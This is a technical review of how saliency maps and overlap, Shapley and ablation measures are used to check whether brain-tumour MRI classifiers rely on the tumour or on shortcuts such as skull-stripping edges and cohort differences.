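Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on six newer networks that classify 2D brain images as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. Three of them, all vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), had 33% to 42% of their Grad-CAM values in the outer tenth of the image, compared with less than 4% for the other three. When Asare blanked out everything except the brain, the accuracy of the three vision transformers fell by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, about the same as the 0.9 to 1.3 points for the others. A bright border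 in the map therefore did not show that a network depended on the background.

This test does not settle the question for the brain's outline, which was still visible in the blanked images. The background also contained usable information. Asare trained simple classifiers on features from networks not yet adapted to these images, and the classifiers reached 84% to 89% accuracy on the background alone, where guessing would give 25%. The adapted networks scored only 26% to 40% on the background alone, so a network can make little use of a cue that is available in the data.

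### Brain outlines in other MRI classifiers

Several groups have since found that networks can use the outline left by skull-stripping, the step that removes the skull from a scan. Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, showed that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases even when shape has no clinical relevance to the task. They removed this effect by warping the scans so that all the brain contours matched. BraTS also combines scans from several institutions, so a similar effect could occur there.

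The most detailed work is on Alzheimer's disease. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained 3D networks on 642 T1 scans from 128 patients and 290 healthy controls, all from one scanner. They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the voxels. On complete scans, the highest relevance values were on the scalp and skull. After skull-stripping, they were mainly along the new edge of the brain. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 4.5 to 6.4 percentage points higher with skull-stripping.

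For Alzheimer's disease, however, the brain's outline contains real diagnostic information, because the disease shrinks the brain. In the same study, a simple statistical model using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0%, as good as the best ordinary network. Tinauer and colleagues thought that the networks mainly measured volume, but they could not rule out that the skull-stripping program traced the brains of patients and controls differently.

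A later experiment changed the scans themselves. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, used 990 scans of patients and 990 of controls of similar age and sex. They turned the scans into black-and-white images by applying a brightness threshold, which removes the texture of grey and white matter but keeps shapes. They then trained a network on each version up to 30 times, with different data splits and random starts:

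| Scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

After skull-stripping, networks given only shape were nearly as accurate as those given the normal scans. This is stronger evidence than a bright edge in a saliency map, because the networks kept their accuracy when the alternative signal was removed. It does not show that all of the shape information was artificial, because the high threshold also preserved the shapes of the ventricles and hippocampus, and it gave 78.0% accuracy without skull-stripping. Accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points, while the 2018 glioma network's 5.3-point improvement came from a single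 comparison.

The group had also tried to make the network look elsewhere. In the 2022 study they added a term to the training objective that rewards the network for placing relevance inside the brain:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i t_i\log \hat t_i\;-\;\sum_p M(p)\,R(p)$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong outputs, where *t* is the correct label and *t̂* is the network's probability. In the second sum, *R* is the relevance of each voxel, and the mask *M* is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The total relevance is fixed, so raising relevance inside the mask lowers it outside. Balanced accuracy rose to between 80.7% and 86.2%, and the relevance in the maps moved to deep tissue beside the ventricles.

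Because this remedy trains the network to produce maps inside the brain, such maps are no longer independent evidence that the network has learned the right signs. Pereira and colleagues changed only the scans, so their new maps could still have highlighted the border.

The maps can also show differences that accuracy does not. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a type of scan related to iron content. Accuracy was 77.0% for a network trained on skull-stripped scans and 75.9% for one trained with the relevance term on complete scans. The first network's maps pointed to brain outline and volume, while the second's highlighted the basal ganglia, where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

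Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy from images that gave no information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to radiologists having chosen the dataset's 2D slices, since the choice could reveal the type of tumour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Networks that take the whole 3D scan, like those of Pereira and colleagues, avoid this particular problem.

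In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 3D networks on 20,000 brain scans at eight levels of preprocessing. At the two lowest levels, with raw or weakly standardised brightness, training failed before completing one pass through the data. The lowest level that worked standardised brightness over the foreground, much as Pereira and colleagues had done with the brain mask. Heavier preprocessing added little for gliomas. In predicting IDH status, the best heavier level raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.877 (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.024 to +0.050). That level warped every brain to a common template and took 37 times as long. Warping could also remove some of the mass effect that radiologists look for in a glioma.

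### Four example maps

Pereira and colleagues also examined whether the maps of individual patients agreed with radiological knowledge. After the change in standardisation, they published maps for four patients, two from each network:

| Network | True grade | Network's grade | Where the maps were bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | HGG | HGG | Grad-CAM on the tumour; guided backpropagation on both tumour lesions and the ventricles |
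| Whole brain | HGG | LGG | Grad-CAM scattered across the brain; guided backpropagation on the ventricles |
| Tumour box | HGG | HGG | The transition from necrosis to enhancing tumour and oedema |
| Tumour box | LGG | HGG | The enhancing part of the tumour |

The saliency maps agree best with radiological knowledge for the correctly graded HGG in the tumour box. Guided backpropagation and the more detailed Grad-CAM map were both bright on the tumour's enhancing rim. The box already guarantees that the maps fall near the tumour, so the useful information is their position within it. But the rim is also one of the sharpest edges in the box, so a network that responded to strong contrast of any kind could produce similar maps.

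In the LGG that the network misclassified as HGG, the maps highlighted enhancing tissue. Pereira and colleagues concluded that enhancement had probably caused the error, and they suggested that the tumour might be progressing and need monitoring. That is possible, but some low-grade gliomas enhance without progressing, so the error could have occurred without progression. The map would reassure a radiologist because the network seems to have used a recognised sign of high grade, although that sign was misleading in this patient.

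The scattered Grad-CAM map of the missed HGG is harder to interpret. Pereira and colleagues took it as a possible warning that the output was unreliable, because it was bright in regions without tumour. However, the map shows the evidence for LGG, the grade the network chose. Radiologists recognise LGG partly by the absence of signs such as enhancement and mass effect, and an absent sign has no obvious location. A scattered map might therefore be normal for LGG outputs, including correct ones. The four examples include no correctly graded LGG for comparison.

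### Why the ventricles?

The whole-brain network's guided backpropagation maps were often bright on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain. Pereira and colleagues give no count, but they suggest the network may have learned to use mass effect on the ventricles as a sign of malignancy. They add that glioma cells may originate in the subventricular zone, the tissue beside the ventricles, and that patients with tumours near it have a worse prognosis. The prognosis study they cite is about survival with low-grade astrocytomas, so it does not show that ventricles help to separate the grades.

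They proposed this explanation after seeing the maps and did not test it. They also used it to explain the missed HGG, which affected the ventricles less than the correctly graded one did. That difference is consistent with the explanation, but the comparison involves only two patients. They would have had much stronger evidence if they had shown that the HGG score rises with ventricular displacement across the test set, or that it changes when someone alters the ventricles in a scan.

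At least two other explanations are plausible. Guided backpropagation may highlight the ventricles because they have some of the sharpest edges inside the brain. The result may also reflect the method's weakness at separating classes, which the review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* also reports in networks for Alzheimer's disease, where LRP maps did better.

The network could also have been estimating age. Ventricles grow larger with age, and patients with glioblastoma are older on average than those with lower-grade gliomas, so estimating age might improve the network's grading without using any information about the tumour. Networks can detect personal characteristics from brain scans even when people cannot see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group in which Alzheimer's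 classifiers used signals related to sex and race. A tumour usually pushes the ventricles to one side, while ageing enlarges both, so mass effect and age should leave different traces.

The Alzheimer's networks trained with the relevance term also focused on tissue beside the ventricles. Tinauer and colleagues listed several possible causes, including larger ventricles, white matter damage, iron and deposits of contrast agent, but said their experiment could not separate them. Rahman and colleagues argue more broadly that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate explanations made after training, and that researchers often rely on intuition, which is open to bias. Someone who knows about mass effect can find a sensible reason for either bright ventricles or a bright tumour in a saliency map.

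### Finding a fault and doubting a single grade

Pereira and colleagues used saliency maps to find a systematic fault and to judge whether a single patient's grade was reliable. Their study supports the first use much better than the second.

A developer can look for a systematic fault by comparing the maps of many patients. A bright brain border in many of them is suspicious even if no single map is accurate, and the developer can change the preprocessing and look again. A false alarm means some lost time and another training run. Pereira and colleagues point out that in 2018 the border would have gone unnoticed without the maps, because the accuracy already looked competitive. However, a map is unlikely to reveal a fault that coincides with the tumour, or one spread over the whole image, such as a difference in brightness between scanners.

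Judging a single grade is harder, because the doctor has one map and does not yet know the true grade. The map helps only if implausible maps are more common with wrong grades than with correct ones, which Jin, Li and Hamarneh later tested with neurosurgeons. Pereira and colleagues did not measure this, and their networks made only six and four errors on the test set after the change, too few for a reliable estimate. In the two errors they illustrate, a doctor who distrusted maps that missed the tumour would have questioned the HGG graded as LGG but accepted the enhancing LGG graded as HGG.

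## Do later glioma networks look at the tumour?

Pereira and colleagues judged four example maps by eye, and other groups used the same method for several years. By 2026 some groups were measuring how much the maps overlap with tumour masks. The most detailed of these studies suggests that a network can learn to focus on the tumour from grade labels alone, although the paper does not fully specify the overlap calculation.

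Later studies used larger networks but published no more example maps. Van der Voort, Incekara and colleagues (2020), in *WHO 2016 subtyping and automated segmentation of glioma using multi-task deep learning*, trained a 3D network on 1,508 patients from 16 institutes and tested it on 240 patients from separate collections. It separated LGG from HGG with an AUC of 0.91. They published SmoothGrad maps for two patients. The highest values were on a bright rim on FLAIR in the LGG patient and on enhancing spots around the necrosis on T1c in the HGG patient. Both maps match what a radiologist would expect. But the network was also trained to outline the tumour, so many of its filters had to respond to tumour tissue whatever evidence it used for the grade.

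The network misgraded one grade 2 oligodendroglioma as grade 4, probably because the tumour had bright spots on T1c. Van der Voort and colleagues noticed that the spots were also bright on the T1 scan, taken before the contrast agent, so they were most likely calcium deposits rather than enhancement. A saliency map centred on those spots would have looked as convincing as the one for the HGG patient.

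Aresta, Palmirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Brain Tumor Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, reviewed 31 studies of glioma segmentation from 2022 to early 2025, eight of which also classified the tumours. They found only limited evidence on explanation methods for either task.

### How to measure overlap

To measure overlap, a developer first applies a threshold to the saliency map, which leaves a region *A* of high values, and then compares *A* with the tumour mask *B*. The two usual measures are the Dice coefficient and intersection over union (IoU):

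$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The bars stand for volume. Suppose the tumour is 100 ml, the high-value region is 150 ml, and they overlap by 75 ml. Dice is then 150/250 = 0.60 and IoU is 75/175 = 0.43. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For a single scan, IoU always equals Dice/(2 − Dice), so reporting both adds no information.

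Neither measure shows whether a map is too large or too small. A region of only 43 ml entirely inside the same tumour also has a Dice of 0.60.

The activation ratio needs no threshold. It divides the mean map value inside the mask by the mean value outside it, and a second step converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R=\frac{\mu_{\text{inside}}}{\mu_{\text{outside}}},\qquad R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R}{R+1}$$

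With means of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside, the ratio is 3 and the normalised ratio is 0.75. A map with the same value everywhere has a ratio of 1 and a normalised ratio of 0.5.

### A network trained without tumour masks

Andrianos and colleagues used all three measures on a network that never received a tumour mask. They collected 1,194 patients from four public cohorts and gave the network the whole brain on T1c and FLAIR. An automated search tried 50 of 2,016 possible designs, and the final network has only about 1.3 million weights. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into five groups and tests on each group after training on the other four. They did this for three random splits, 15 training runs in all. Mean accuracy was 88.3% but fell to 75.5% in an external test.

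Two of the cohorts, UCSF-PDGM and EGD, came with tumour masks. For 82 of their patients, none of whom the network had seen in training, Andrianos and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps and kept the voxels above the 90th percentile:

| Measure | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Dice | 0.67 ± 0.21 |
| IoU | 0.56 ± 0.26 |
| Normalised activation ratio | 0.73 ± 0.20 |

The overlap was slightly better for HGG than for LGG. All the maps came from one "representative" run out of 15. A test group should contain about 204 patients from the two cohorts, but the researchers do not explain how they arrived at 82.

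This is more informative than the two maps from 2020. The network learned only from the grade labels, so any concentration on the tumour must have developed because it helped with grading. The strength of that concentration depends on the calculation.

### Which voxels did the threshold count?

Andrianos and colleagues define their threshold only as the 90th percentile of the activation map, without stating which voxels they counted. The top tenth of the 10.4-litre input box is about 1,040 ml, while the top tenth of the brain, which fills about 1.4 litres of the box, is about 140 ml. The choice limits how high Dice can be, even for a map that coincides with the tumour as well as its size allows:

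| Tumour volume | Highest possible Dice, whole box | Highest possible Dice, brain only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ml | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 100 ml | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 200 ml | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The published mean cannot come from the top tenth of the whole box, because a Dice of 0.67 would then require a tumour of about 520 ml, more than a third of the brain.

It could still come from a percentile over the whole box if more than nine tenths of the map's voxels were exactly zero. The 90th percentile would then also be zero, and the region would include every voxel with a positive value. But such a map would be nearly empty outside the tumour, and its normalised ratio would be close to 1, well above 0.73.

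The activation ratio has a similar problem with the background. Suppose a map is constant throughout the brain and zero outside it, so it contains no information about the tumour. For a 100 ml tumour, the map's normalised ratio would be 0.5 if the program counted only the brain, but 0.89 if it counted the whole box. The reported 0.73 (a ratio of about 2.7) is therefore good evidence of concentration on the tumour if the program counted only the brain, but no evidence if it counted the whole box.

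The numbers fit together best if Andrianos and colleagues made both calculations inside the brain. If so, the result is impressive, because a randomly placed tenth of the brain would have an expected Dice of only about 0.08 with a 100 ml tumour.

One discrepancy remains. With a mean Dice of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.21, the mean IoU can be at most about 0.55, or just under 0.56 with the most favourable rounding. Reaching even that limit would require a perfect match in about three patients out of ten, which is hardly credible for maps this coarse. The averaging may have differed from the description.

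Other studies use other thresholds, and their results vary widely:

- *BrainFusionNet* (2026) covers 400 two-dimensional glioma slices from BraTS 2020. The region consists of all pixels above 40% of the map's maximum. The mean Dice was 0.82. On average the region covered 93% of the tumour, and 25% of it lay outside.
- Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, worked with two-dimensional T1c images of gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours. They chose the percentile separately for each image to give the highest Dice. The mean was still only 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights locations within a feature map differently.

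Nguezet and colleagues trained their networks to outline tumours as well as classify them, and used the correct mask to set the threshold. Both choices should have raised their scores. Pituitary tumours made up 40% of their images and are usually small, which may explain part of the low result. A Dice of 0.82 in one study and 0.25 in another therefore does not mean that the first network relied more on the tumour. A fairer comparison would apply one threshold rule to both networks on the same scans and report the score of a random region of equal size.

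### Could the network have recognised the cohort?

Good overlap does not exclude a shortcut elsewhere in the image, and the cohorts of Andrianos and colleagues offered one. They differ greatly in their mix of grades:

| Cohort | LGG (grades 2 and 3) | HGG (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|
| REMBRANDT | 49 | 19 |
| TCGA-LGG | 105 | 0 |
| UCSF-PDGM | 92 | 378 |
| EGD | 196 | 355 |
| Total | 442 | 752 |

Always guessing HGG would be right for 63% of these patients. A program that could tell only which cohort a patient came from, perhaps from traces of scanners or image processing, could output LGG for the first two cohorts and HGG for the others, and would be right for 887 of the 1,194 patients, or 74%. The network's 88% is clearly higher, so it must have learned more than how to recognise the cohort, but that could have contributed.

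Andrianos and colleagues were aware of the risk and repeated the cross-validation with the same mix of cohorts and grades in every fold. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.5%, and they concluded that the cohort was not the main source of the network's performance. The check cannot support this conclusion because it keeps the link between cohort and grade the same in training and testing. Every TCGA-LGG patient has LGG, in the training and test folds alike, so a network that inferred grade from cohort would do just as well as before. The same objection applies to their test on 180 held-out patients from the same four cohorts, in which accuracy was 85.6%.

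A different analysis in the paper may be better evidence. In 175 patients either T1c or FLAIR was missing, and the researchers filled the empty channel with zeros. They mention that scans are often incomplete in REMBRANDT and TCGA-LGG, which together have 173 patients, 154 of them with LGG. If the patients with missing sequences came mostly from these cohorts, a blank channel would have strongly suggested LGG. But accuracy rose to 90.5% when the researchers used only the 1,019 patients with both sequences. If these were mostly UCSF-PDGM and EGD patients, knowing the cohort would not have helped to guess the grade, because HGG is the majority in both. Always guessing HGG would have been right for about 72% of them. The paper does not list the missing sequences by cohort, so this is an inference.

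The external test removes the link between cohort and grade more directly. Andrianos and colleagues left REMBRANDT out of training and tested the network on its 68 patients. The network's accuracy was 75.5%, only slightly better than the 72% it would get by always guessing LGG. Four comparison networks reached 70% to 72%. The AUC of 0.846 is more favourable, since it does not depend on the cut-off.

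The accuracy and F1 score imply that the network recognised about 17 of the 19 HGG patients but only about 34 of the 49 with LGG. It leaned towards HGG, which made up 65% of its training patients but only 28% of REMBRANDT. The fall in accuracy could come from this difference in grade mix, from older or different scanners, or from the loss of a cohort shortcut, but the test cannot separate these causes. The Grad-CAM comparison did not include REMBRANDT, so it is unknown whether the maps still fell on the tumour in the patients where the network did worst.

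### Necrosis, enhancement and the size of a region

Checking that a saliency map highlights the tumour is a weak test, because LGG and HGG patients both have one. A more specific test is whether the map changes with grade as a radiologist would expect. Andrianos and colleagues measured how Grad-CAM activation was divided among the tumour's subregions in UCSF-PDGM patients. Necrosis and enhancing tumour received a larger share in HGG than in LGG, where it was minimal. In the LGG examples, the highest values were mainly around oedema.

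This pattern agrees with the radiological signs of high grade, but it would also appear if the network made no distinction within the tumour. HGG usually contains necrosis and enhancing tumour, while LGG often has little of either. The following invented tumours have a map with the same value in every tumour voxel:

| Subregion | HGG volume | Share of activation | LGG volume | Share of activation |
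|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necrosis | 20 ml | 20% | 0 ml | 0% |
| Enhancing tumour | 25 ml | 25% | 2 ml | 4% |
| Oedema and other tumour | 55 ml | 55% | 48 ml | 96% |

A simple correction divides a region's share of the activation by its share of the tumour's volume:

$$E_r=\frac{\text{activation in region } r\,/\,\text{activation in the whole tumour}}{\text{volume of region } r\,/\,\text{volume of the whole tumour}}$$

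A value of 1 means that the region's share of the activation equals its share of the volume. If enhancing tumour made up 25% of the volume and received 50% of the activation, the value would be 2. Andrianos and colleagues report only the shares of activation, uncorrected for region size. Position also matters. Necrosis tends to lie in the middle of a tumour, so a blurred map centred on the tumour would peak there even if the network responded to the whole tumour.

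Region size is also the main question about a result in *Hierarchical Perfusion Graphs for Tumor Heterogeneity Modeling in Glioma Molecular Subtyping* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Their network predicts IDH status, loss of 1p and 19q, and grade from perfusion MRI and the four standard sequences. A program first divides the tumour into regions with similar patterns of blood flow, then divides these into smaller parts by their brightness on the four sequences. The network passes information between neighbouring regions and combines it into a prediction. In 48 test patients, the AUC was 0.96 for IDH status and 0.84 for grade.

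Jang and colleagues computed a gradient score for each region and spread it over the region's voxels. Saliency in the enhancing tumour was more than 12 times as high in IDH-wildtype patients as in IDH-mutant ones (*p* < 0.001). They took this to confirm that the network used signs of new blood vessel growth, which is typical of IDH-wildtype tumours.

The researchers do not report correcting for the size of the enhancing region. If they summed saliency over its voxels, a wildtype tumour with 24 ml of enhancing tissue would score 12 times as high as a mutant one with 2 ml, even if the saliency per millilitre were the same. If they averaged over the voxels instead, size would matter less, but many IDH-mutant tumours have no enhancing tissue, so the result would depend on whether they excluded patients without enhancement or counted them as zero. The small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation,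 but it does not rule out size as one.

### Maps that start inside the tumour

The regions in Jang and colleagues' network contain only voxels from inside the tumour mask, so the network could hardly have produced a map outside the tumour. Its maps can show differences between parts of a tumour, but they cannot show that the network relied on the tumour rather than the rest of the brain.

Al-Quraishi, Zaboon and colleagues (2026), in *A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas*, nevertheless conclude from a Grad-CAM map that their best network relied on tumour tissue more than on healthy brain. Using data from 622 patients, they trained several networks to predict IDH status. A network given only the MRI scans had an AUC of 0.684. Using tumour masks to direct the network to the tumour raised the AUC to 0.895, and the best version, which also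 received measurements of the tumour's shape and texture and the patient's age, sex and tumour grade, reached 0.944. The published map is from this version and shows one correctly classified IDH-wildtype patient, with the high values mostly inside the tumour.

The masks had already directed the network there. A map from the version without masks would have been more informative, especially since that network performed much worse. Grad-CAM also covers only the image part of the network, so it cannot show how much the prediction depended on the other inputs. Grade is a strong clue to IDH status, because about 84% of the grade 2 tumours in this dataset were IDH-mutant and only a small proportion of the grade 4 tumours were. The map could highlight only the tumour even if the prediction came mostly from the grade. This version is also of limited use before surgery, because grade normally comes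 from a tissue sample.

### Evidence outside the mask

A low overlap score is not always a bad sign, because radiologists also look at mass effect, which can appear far from the tumour. An overlap measure would count a map that highlights displaced ventricles as an error. In *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification*, Rustom, Moroze and colleagues (2024) trained 2D networks to distinguish three types of glioma and normal brains. Grad-CAM highlighted tissue next to the tumour in several images and the opposite side of the brain in some. The researchers suggested that the networks had learned to compare the two sides and detect displaced tissue, as radiologists do.

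They did not test this explanation, and the networks could also have produced high values away from the tumour because they were distinguishing the sources of the images. All the normal scans came from one hospital, while most of the glioma scans came from public collections, and they acknowledge that differences in format may have affected the results. In normal brains, one pair of networks had its highest values at the border of the skull. Pereira and colleagues had treated scattered values as a warning that a grade was unreliable, so the two groups drew opposite conclusions from similar maps.

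A few studies of survival have instead compared maps with medical knowledge of the names and functions of brain regions. In *Interpreting deep learning models for glioma survival classification*, Osadebey, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 3D network to classify patients as short-, medium- or long-term survivors. They averaged the Grad-CAM maps for each class and used an atlas to identify the regions with high values. The hippocampus, the thalamus and the left insula appeared only for short survival, and the corpus callosum and the right insula only for long survival. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier studies in which tumours that were central or near regions with vital functions had a worse prognosis.

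The agreement is partial, since the corpus callosum is itself a central structure. Some agreement was also likely whatever the network learned, because the input contained only the segmented tumour, so an average map mostly shows where each group's tumours were. With 30 to 46 training patients per group, a few tumours can determine whether a region appears on the left or the right. The best version of the method classified only 16 of 29 validation patients correctly, so it is very doubtful that the network had learned a reliable link between location and survival.

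Another survival study, *Interpretable Machine Learning with Brain Image and Survival Data* (2022), compares maps of SHAP values, a type of Shapley value, with the tumour's subregions in two patients. The values were high around the tumour in both, but the researchers judged that this type of network had not converged in training, and its accuracy on validation patients was only 55%. In the patient with the shorter survival, they noted high values where the surgeon had removed part of the tumour. But the BraTS 2020 scans were taken before surgery, as Osadebey and colleagues state, so they could not have shown such an area. The dataset lists how much of each tumour the surgeon later removed, and the researchers seem to have relied on that record when interpreting the map.

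## Which MRI sequences do the networks rely on?

Developers also want a score for each sequence, because overlap between a saliency map and the tumour does not show which sequences the network used. "Sequence importance" (or "modality importance") can refer to at least four measures, which can rank the same sequences differently.

### Four measures of sequence importance

- Single-sequence accuracy is how well a network performs when the developer trains and tests it on one sequence alone.
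- Blanking loss is how much accuracy a network trained on all the sequences loses when the developer replaces one of them with an empty image.
- A sequence's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the others, over every order in which the developer could add them.
- Saliency share is the fraction of a saliency map's total that falls on one sequence.

Single-sequence accuracy measures how much a network can learn about grade from one sequence, so it mostly describes the data. Blanking loss and saliency share describe one trained network. A Shapley value can describe either the data or a trained network, depending on whether the developer trains a new network for every combination of sequences or blanks the inputs of a single network.

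The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose T2 and FLAIR contain exactly the same information about grade, and either one is enough to grade 80% of patients correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Two networks trained on both sequences reach 80%, but one ignores T2, while the other can grade from whichever sequence is present.

| Measure | Ignores T2: T2 | Ignores T2: FLAIR | Can use either: T2 | Can use either: FLAIR |
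|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sequence accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blanking loss | 0 points | 30 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value (blanked inputs) | 0 points | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Saliency share (gradient map) | 0% | 100% | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

Single-sequence accuracy is the same for both networks because it is measured on other networks, trained separately. For the network that can use either sequence, blanking loss is zero for each, because the other sequence is still available. Without both, that network would do no better than chance. Its Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two sequences.

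Real sequences overlap in a similar way, though less completely. *Segmentation of Brain Metastases in MRI* (2024) notes that T2 and FLAIR both highlight fluid, and that T1 and T1c share structural information. Sequences can also be more informative together than separately. T1 alone shows little about a tumour's grade, but a radiologist needs it to distinguish enhancement from tissue that was already bright before the contrast injection, such as the calcium deposits that probably misled the network of van der Voort and colleagues. Testing each sequence alone would not measure this contribution.

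A network that was never trained on blank sequences may respond to one unpredictably, so the accuracy lost when a sequence is blanked partly measures the network's reaction to an unnatural image. The network of Andrianos and colleagues did have blank channels in training, because 60 patients had only T1c and 115 had only FLAIR, but it may have learned to treat a blank channel as a sign of LGG. Blanking FLAIR could then change the predicted grade for that reason alone.

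Permutation avoids blank images by replacing a patient's sequence with the same sequence from another patient. Each image looks natural, but the network receives images of two different brains. Another option is to blank sequences at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. Andrianos and colleagues did this with probabilities of 10%, 15% and 20%, and accuracy was 90.3% to 90.8%, about the same as the 90.5% for patients with complete scans. They wanted a network that tolerates missing scans, and they did not report how much accuracy it lost when T1c or FLAIR was absent.

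Training a separate network for each sequence avoids unnatural inputs, but the results no longer describe the original network. A network trained without T1c may learn to use signs on FLAIR that a network trained with both sequences does not use. The results also depend on the learning method. *Comparison of MRI Sequences to Predict IDH Mutation Status in Gliomas* (2024) tested four algorithms on each of the four standard sequences. Lasso regression did best, slightly ahead of a random forest, and the other two algorithms did worse.

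Jin and colleagues calculated saliency share by adding up the positive values of each sequence's map. Their sixteen methods varied widely in how well these sums reproduced the order of the Shapley values.

### The Shapley value of a sequence

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Jin and colleagues treat the MRI sequences as players and the network's accuracy on test patients as the winnings. The value of sequence *m* is

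$$\varphi_m=\sum_{c\,\subseteq\,\mathcal M\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\Big(v(c\cup\{m\})-v(c)\Big)$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of all sequences and *M* is their number. The sum runs over every combination *c* of the sequences other than *m*, including the empty one, and *v*(*c*) is the accuracy with that combination. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the sequences in which exactly those in *c* come before *m*. With four sequences, the gain from adding *m* has a weight of 1/4 when no other sequence is present, 1/4 when all three others are, and 1/12 for each of the six combinations in between. The Shapley values of all the sequences add up to the accuracy with every sequence minus the accuracy with none.

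Andrianos and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but they published the accuracies needed for two sequences:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guessing HGG) | 62.98% |
| T1c only | 79.35% |
| FLAIR only | 78.36% |
| T1c and FLAIR | 88.25% |

Two sequences have only two possible orders, so each gain counts for half:

$$\varphi_{\text{T1c}}=\tfrac12\big[(79.35-62.98)+(88.25-78.36)\big]=\tfrac12\,(16.37+9.89)\approx 13.1$$

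$$\varphi_{\text{FLAIR}}=\tfrac12\big[(78.36-62.98)+(88.25-79.35)\big]=\tfrac12\,(15.38+8.90)\approx 12.1$$

T1c accounts for 13.1 percentage points of the improvement over guessing and FLAIR for 12.1, a split of 52% to 48%. These accuracies come from separately trained networks, not from one network with inputs removed, so the values measure how much this type of network can learn from each sequence. The network trained on both sequences could still rely on one much more than the other.

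With two sequences, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the single-sequence accuracies, here 0.99 points. That is less than the standard deviation across training runs (1.55 points for T1c and 2.55 for FLAIR). T1c's lead is slightly larger in AUC, at 0.865 against 0.840 for FLAIR, but the two sequences are still close.

The Shapley calculation is more useful for showing how the two sequences overlap. Used separately, the sequences improve on guessing by 16.37 and 15.38 points, a total of 31.75, but together they improve on it by only 25.27. Some of what the networks learned from T1c was therefore probably also available from FLAIR. Adding either sequence to the other still gained about 9 or 10 points, which supports Andrianos and colleagues' view that the two are complementary.

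Jin and colleagues calculated Shapley values from one trained network at a time, setting the missing sequences to zero. The values describe that network, but their starting point is arbitrary. If all four sequences are zero, every patient gets the same output, so the accuracy is the share of patients in whichever class the network predicts. Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024), in *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, count 259 HGG and 76 LGG patients in the 2019 edition of BraTS, so the accuracy without any sequence would be 77% or 23%. That difference would shift each of the four Shapley values by about 14 percentage points. The ranking would stay the same, but the sizes would be hard to compare between networks.

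Jin and colleagues also calculated a version in which they set only the tumour region of a sequence to zero. This version measures how much the network relies on the tumour's appearance in that sequence, excluding anything it uses from the rest of the brain.

### Should T1c matter more than FLAIR?

Contrast enhancement and the enhancing rim are the best-known signs of high grade, and both appear on T1c, so a radiologist might expect T1c to dominate grading. In Jin and colleagues' survey, one neurosurgeon reported spending "90% of my time" on T1c and about 2% on each of the other sequences, and said that many colleagues look only at FLAIR and T1c. Shapley values of 13.1 and 12.1 seem inconsistent with this emphasis on T1c.

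The neurosurgeon's figure is weak evidence about grading. The survey covered five residents and one fellow, who averaged about three years in neurosurgery. Reading time also doesn't measure accuracy. A doctor may need only seconds to see on FLAIR that a tumour is large and surrounded by oedema, then spend minutes on T1c following the edge of the enhancing tissue, partly to plan an operation. Someone who spends 90% of the time on T1c has still looked at the other sequences.

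The expectation is also too strong if it means that T1c alone should determine the grade, because many lower-grade gliomas enhance and most molecular glioblastomas do not. FLAIR also shows the tumour's extent and the surrounding oedema.

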